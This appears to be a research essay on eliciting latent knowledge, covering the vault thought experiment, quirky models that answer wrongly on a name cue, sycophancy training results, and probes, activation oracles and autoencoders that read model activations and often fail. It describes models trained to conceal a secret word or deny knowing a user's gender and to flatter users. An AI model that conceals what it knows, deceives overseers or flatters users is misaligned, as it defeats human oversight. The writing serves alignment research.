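Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may output either one. Under this definition, a strategy that produced an honest agent in 99 runs out of 100 would still be indifferent. The theorem therefore shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent, but it doesn't limit how likely they are to get one.

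Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as a limit on every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, which is slightly broader than what they prove. Suppose two agents behave alike in training, gradient descent always selects the one that needs fewer computational resources, and the developers know that this is the honest one. Training would then favour the honest agent, even though the feedback concerned only behaviour. The earlier comparison of the resources the two reporters need was an attempt to find such a preference.

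*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method that can make true answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The model trains with labels describing how reliable its evaluator is, then after training receives a label describing a better evaluator than any it has met. In one test, a language model checked users' answers to one-digit sums, under a reward that favoured agreeing with the user. After ordinary training, it approved an average of 47.9% of the wrong answers. With the new method and a label describing a strict evaluator, the average fell to 21.6%. But the result depended heavily on the random seed, and three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic.

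The theorem's summary does not cover a penalty on internal structure, because such a penalty depends on more than behaviour. The formal framework cannot express one either, since it defines an agent only as a rule that assigns behaviour to each situation, with no activations. So the theorem does not rule out human-alignment training.

It doesn't support it either. A penalty can help only if it separates the honest agent from the one that imitates the evaluator. The two networks described earlier share the encoding (0.1D, C), but one answers from D and the other from C. Any penalty on the similarity geometry of that layer is the same for both, so training would still favor neither and the theorem would still apply. A penalty based on interchange interventions could separate them, provided people can say what the output should be after each swap.

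The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent share the same variables. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be when nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question. Human-alignment training is meant to make the variables shared. Even if it succeeded completely, it would only satisfy the theorem's assumption, and the agent might still report what the evaluator would believe.

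### If a reporter could always go one step further

A different argument starts from the assumption that somebody has solved ontology identification. Suppose a method takes correct labels for a limited set of easy cases and always finds a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". Suppose this reporter also always answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. That answer must be correct, so the developers can add the case to their labels and run the method again.

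If they can always find a predictor whose activations contain the information the next reporter needs, the process can stop only when it has covered every case. A finite set of labels about simple scenes would then determine how to apply a concept in every situation, including ones nobody has imagined.

Proponents of the argument doubt this. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. Whether the change matters depends on what people value about dogs and diamonds, and the labels contained no information about that. The proponents suspect that no method can offer both guarantees from such labels, but they haven't proved this, nor have they shown that the repeated steps would converge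 on full coverage.

Critics reply that ELK needs answers only where the question is clear-cut. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" otherwise, and the search could avoid plans that lead to those cases. The proponents respond that a reporter must understand our values to know which cases to call ambiguous. Somebody who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to flag the dog's case as unusual.

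The critics have the stronger case here when a theft is hidden, because people can agree that a stolen diamond is gone without extending their concept of a diamond. The argument also depends on a guarantee of no errors. If each round had a 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label after 100 rounds would be about 63%. A very reliable but fallible reporter would still be useful, and its existence would not imply a perfect oracle.

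### Models that answer wrongly on cue

To measure how reliable a readout is, researchers need a model that knows the truth, gives wrong answers in some situations, and works on questions they can check. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if the sum's first digit is one too high.

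The researchers trained linear probes on activations from prompts with "Alice" and applied them to prompts with "Bob". A probe could learn either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to answer, since these agree whenever the name is "Alice". They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They then computed

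share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the truth from prompts containing "Alice".

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with "Alice" and tested them on the hardest quarter with "Bob". The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, or 75% of the gap. The models had evidently kept a representation of the truth that did not depend on the answer they gave.

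Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, whereas those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of question it was trained on, which required no labels from prompts with "Bob". When the questions for one model were worded in many different styles, the average share recovered across methods fell from 63% to 41%.

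They also tried to detect wrong answers without working out the right ones. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to easy questions with "Alice", then flagged departures from this pattern. The best detectors distinguished hard questions with "Bob" from hard questions with "Alice" with an average AUROC of 0.95. A similar detector in the vault could warn the owner that the predictor was working in an unusual way, but it couldn't show whether the diamond was gone.

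These are the most encouraging results for readouts so far, but the test is easier than the vault. Bob's rule for addition gives the wrong answer on the training questions too, so the labels rule out a probe that follows it. The remaining danger is a probe that follows the model's output. In the vault, people's beliefs match the truth in every labelled case, so the labels don't rule out the human simulator. The test's questions are also about sums, cities and film-style reviews of products, and models and people share the concepts these involve.

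Mallen and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark by Roger and colleagues that resembles the vault scenario more closely. It trains readouts only on examples where the measurements match the outcome, then tests them on examples where the measurements are misleading.

### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Since people cannot label the hard cases, some researchers look for the truth without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) shows a model a statement and its negation, then trains a probe on the two sets of activations. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the statement and its negation, training minimises the average of

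(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes the probe toward a definite answer. In the vault example, a probe that reports D has zero loss, and so does a probe that reports C, because the camera also either shows the diamond or does not.

CCS needs no labels, so it can train on hard questions as well as easy ones, but on the quirky models this made it worse. A probe trained only on easy questions with "Alice" recovered 54% of the gap on hard questions with "Bob", while one trained on all the questions recovered 15%. A second method without labels fell from 54% to 36%.

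In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more methods, including probes trained on labelled easy tasks. They took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The methods seemed to pick up whatever was most prominent in the activations. With statements by politicians, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

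The character's agreement is the feature most like C, because it concerns what somebody believes. Human-alignment training could help these methods by making truth more prominent among the model's features, or harm them by making human opinion more prominent.

A concept also has to be prominent enough to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In one test, the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. Models can tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the task connected this with quality. The result gives the proposal limited support, since making a human concept more prominent might let such methods find it.

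Rare events were another problem. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Only a probe trained on a separate task, comparing the sizes of numbers, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining methods helped in only some cases. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

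### Asking questions about activations

A probe answers one question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of that model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add an activation vector v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

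h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

Dividing by ‖v‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of tasks such as predicting the text around an activation or answering questions about a model's instructions.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Some models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to state it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models adapted their answers to the user's gender while denying that they knew it, and the oracle also outperformed the earlier internal methods on these. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models that concealed information, so these results are evidence that the readout works beyond its training data.

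Later work found the oracles much less dependable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they confidently made things up when asked for details. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that. In the vault, an oracle doing the same would reconstruct the camera's picture and report what it shows, as a human simulator does.

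Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first, choosing questions that the first part's text did not settle. With other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still frequently made things up. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time, but this happened for only about a fifth of the items. Agreement also wouldn't expose a consistent error, since an oracle that always answered from the camera's picture would give the same answer every time.

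An oracle may also fail to read information that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. Oracles built from a model that kept a word secret very rarely recovered that word. A reporter that shares parameters with the predictor might therefore have the same blind spots.

### Explanations that only look human

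The vault's owner might prefer a full description of the predictor's state to answers to single questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training minimises the average of

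‖h − r(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z the description and r(z) the reconstruction. Nothing in this loss requires the words to have their usual meanings. To encourage readable text, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and a further penalty discourages drift.

The descriptions have proved useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, they suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. In another test, when the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse and converted the change into activations. This altered the rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions also contain false details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check readings of a model's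 beliefs against the truth. Instead, they made a test look more realistic and checked whether the readings changed as expected.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee plausible claims about the text. It compares two autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, the first recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the second 68%, yet 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even for the first, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

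The false descriptions may work because they usually quote the last word of the text correctly, or because their errors vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructing model can learn. Larger models do better, but for Claude Opus 4.6, only 24% of claims about details, such as a stolen diamond, were plausible, compared with 64% of claims about a text's theme. The second autoencoder is the clearest example so far of human-like form without human meaning, because it writes ordinary English and reconstructs activations well, but its sentences would mislead anyone who believed them.

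### Testing human-alignment training directly

The quirky models had no human-alignment training, and the AligNet tests did not involve facts hidden from the people who judged the pictures. The earlier simulated-vault test would combine human-alignment training with hidden facts by comparing a predictor that had this training with one that did not. It should also include a third predictor, trained by the same procedure but without the human choices, because much of AligNet's benefit came from its teacher. All three should forecast the camera's images about equally well, and each should be trained with several random seeds because the results in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* depended heavily on the seed.

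The researchers would train identical probes on each version, using only scenes where D and C agree. They would then test them on scenes where D and C differ, including kinds of deception that appeared in neither the probes' training nor the human judgments. For example, the training might include failed cameras, and the test might include replicas. As in the earlier outline, a second probe would read what people would conclude.

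Researchers should report more than the share of the gap recovered. Suppose all four combinations of D and C are equally common in the test. A probe that follows the camera then has an AUROC of 0.5, which is the floor. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels for all four combinations. The numbers here are invented.

| | No human-alignment training | Human-alignment training |
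|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Probe trained where D and C agree | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Share of gap recovered | 33% | 70% |

The share has more than doubled, although the probe is slightly worse. The training has lowered the ceiling by making D harder to read even with correct labels. If the ceiling stayed at 0.95, an improvement in the probe would support the proposal. If the probe got worse instead, D would still be readable, but the easy labels would have become a poorer guide to it.

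A probe could score well even if the predictor doesn't use what the probe reads, so the experiment needs an intervention check. The researchers would copy the value along the probe's direction from a run where the diamond is stolen in plain sight into a run where it is safe. The forecast should then change to an empty pedestal only if the camera works. A probe that had found C would fail this check when the camera was replaying old footage, because changing C would empty the pedestal in that forecast too. Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements affected a model's output far more than directions from logistic regression did, so that difference is a sensible direction to try first.

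The researchers should also vary what the judges know. One group could see only the pictures, while another also learned what had happened in some known deceptions. If only the second group's judgments helped, the benefit would come from that extra knowledge, and the researchers would have to compare it with the benefit of giving the probe the same facts as labels.

The experiment should also cover predictors of several sizes. On the quirky models, probes recovered more of the gap as the underlying models became more capable, but under the worst-case argument, translation should eventually get harder. If human-alignment training helped steadily less as predictors grew, it would be a poor basis for trusting a predictor much larger than any tested.
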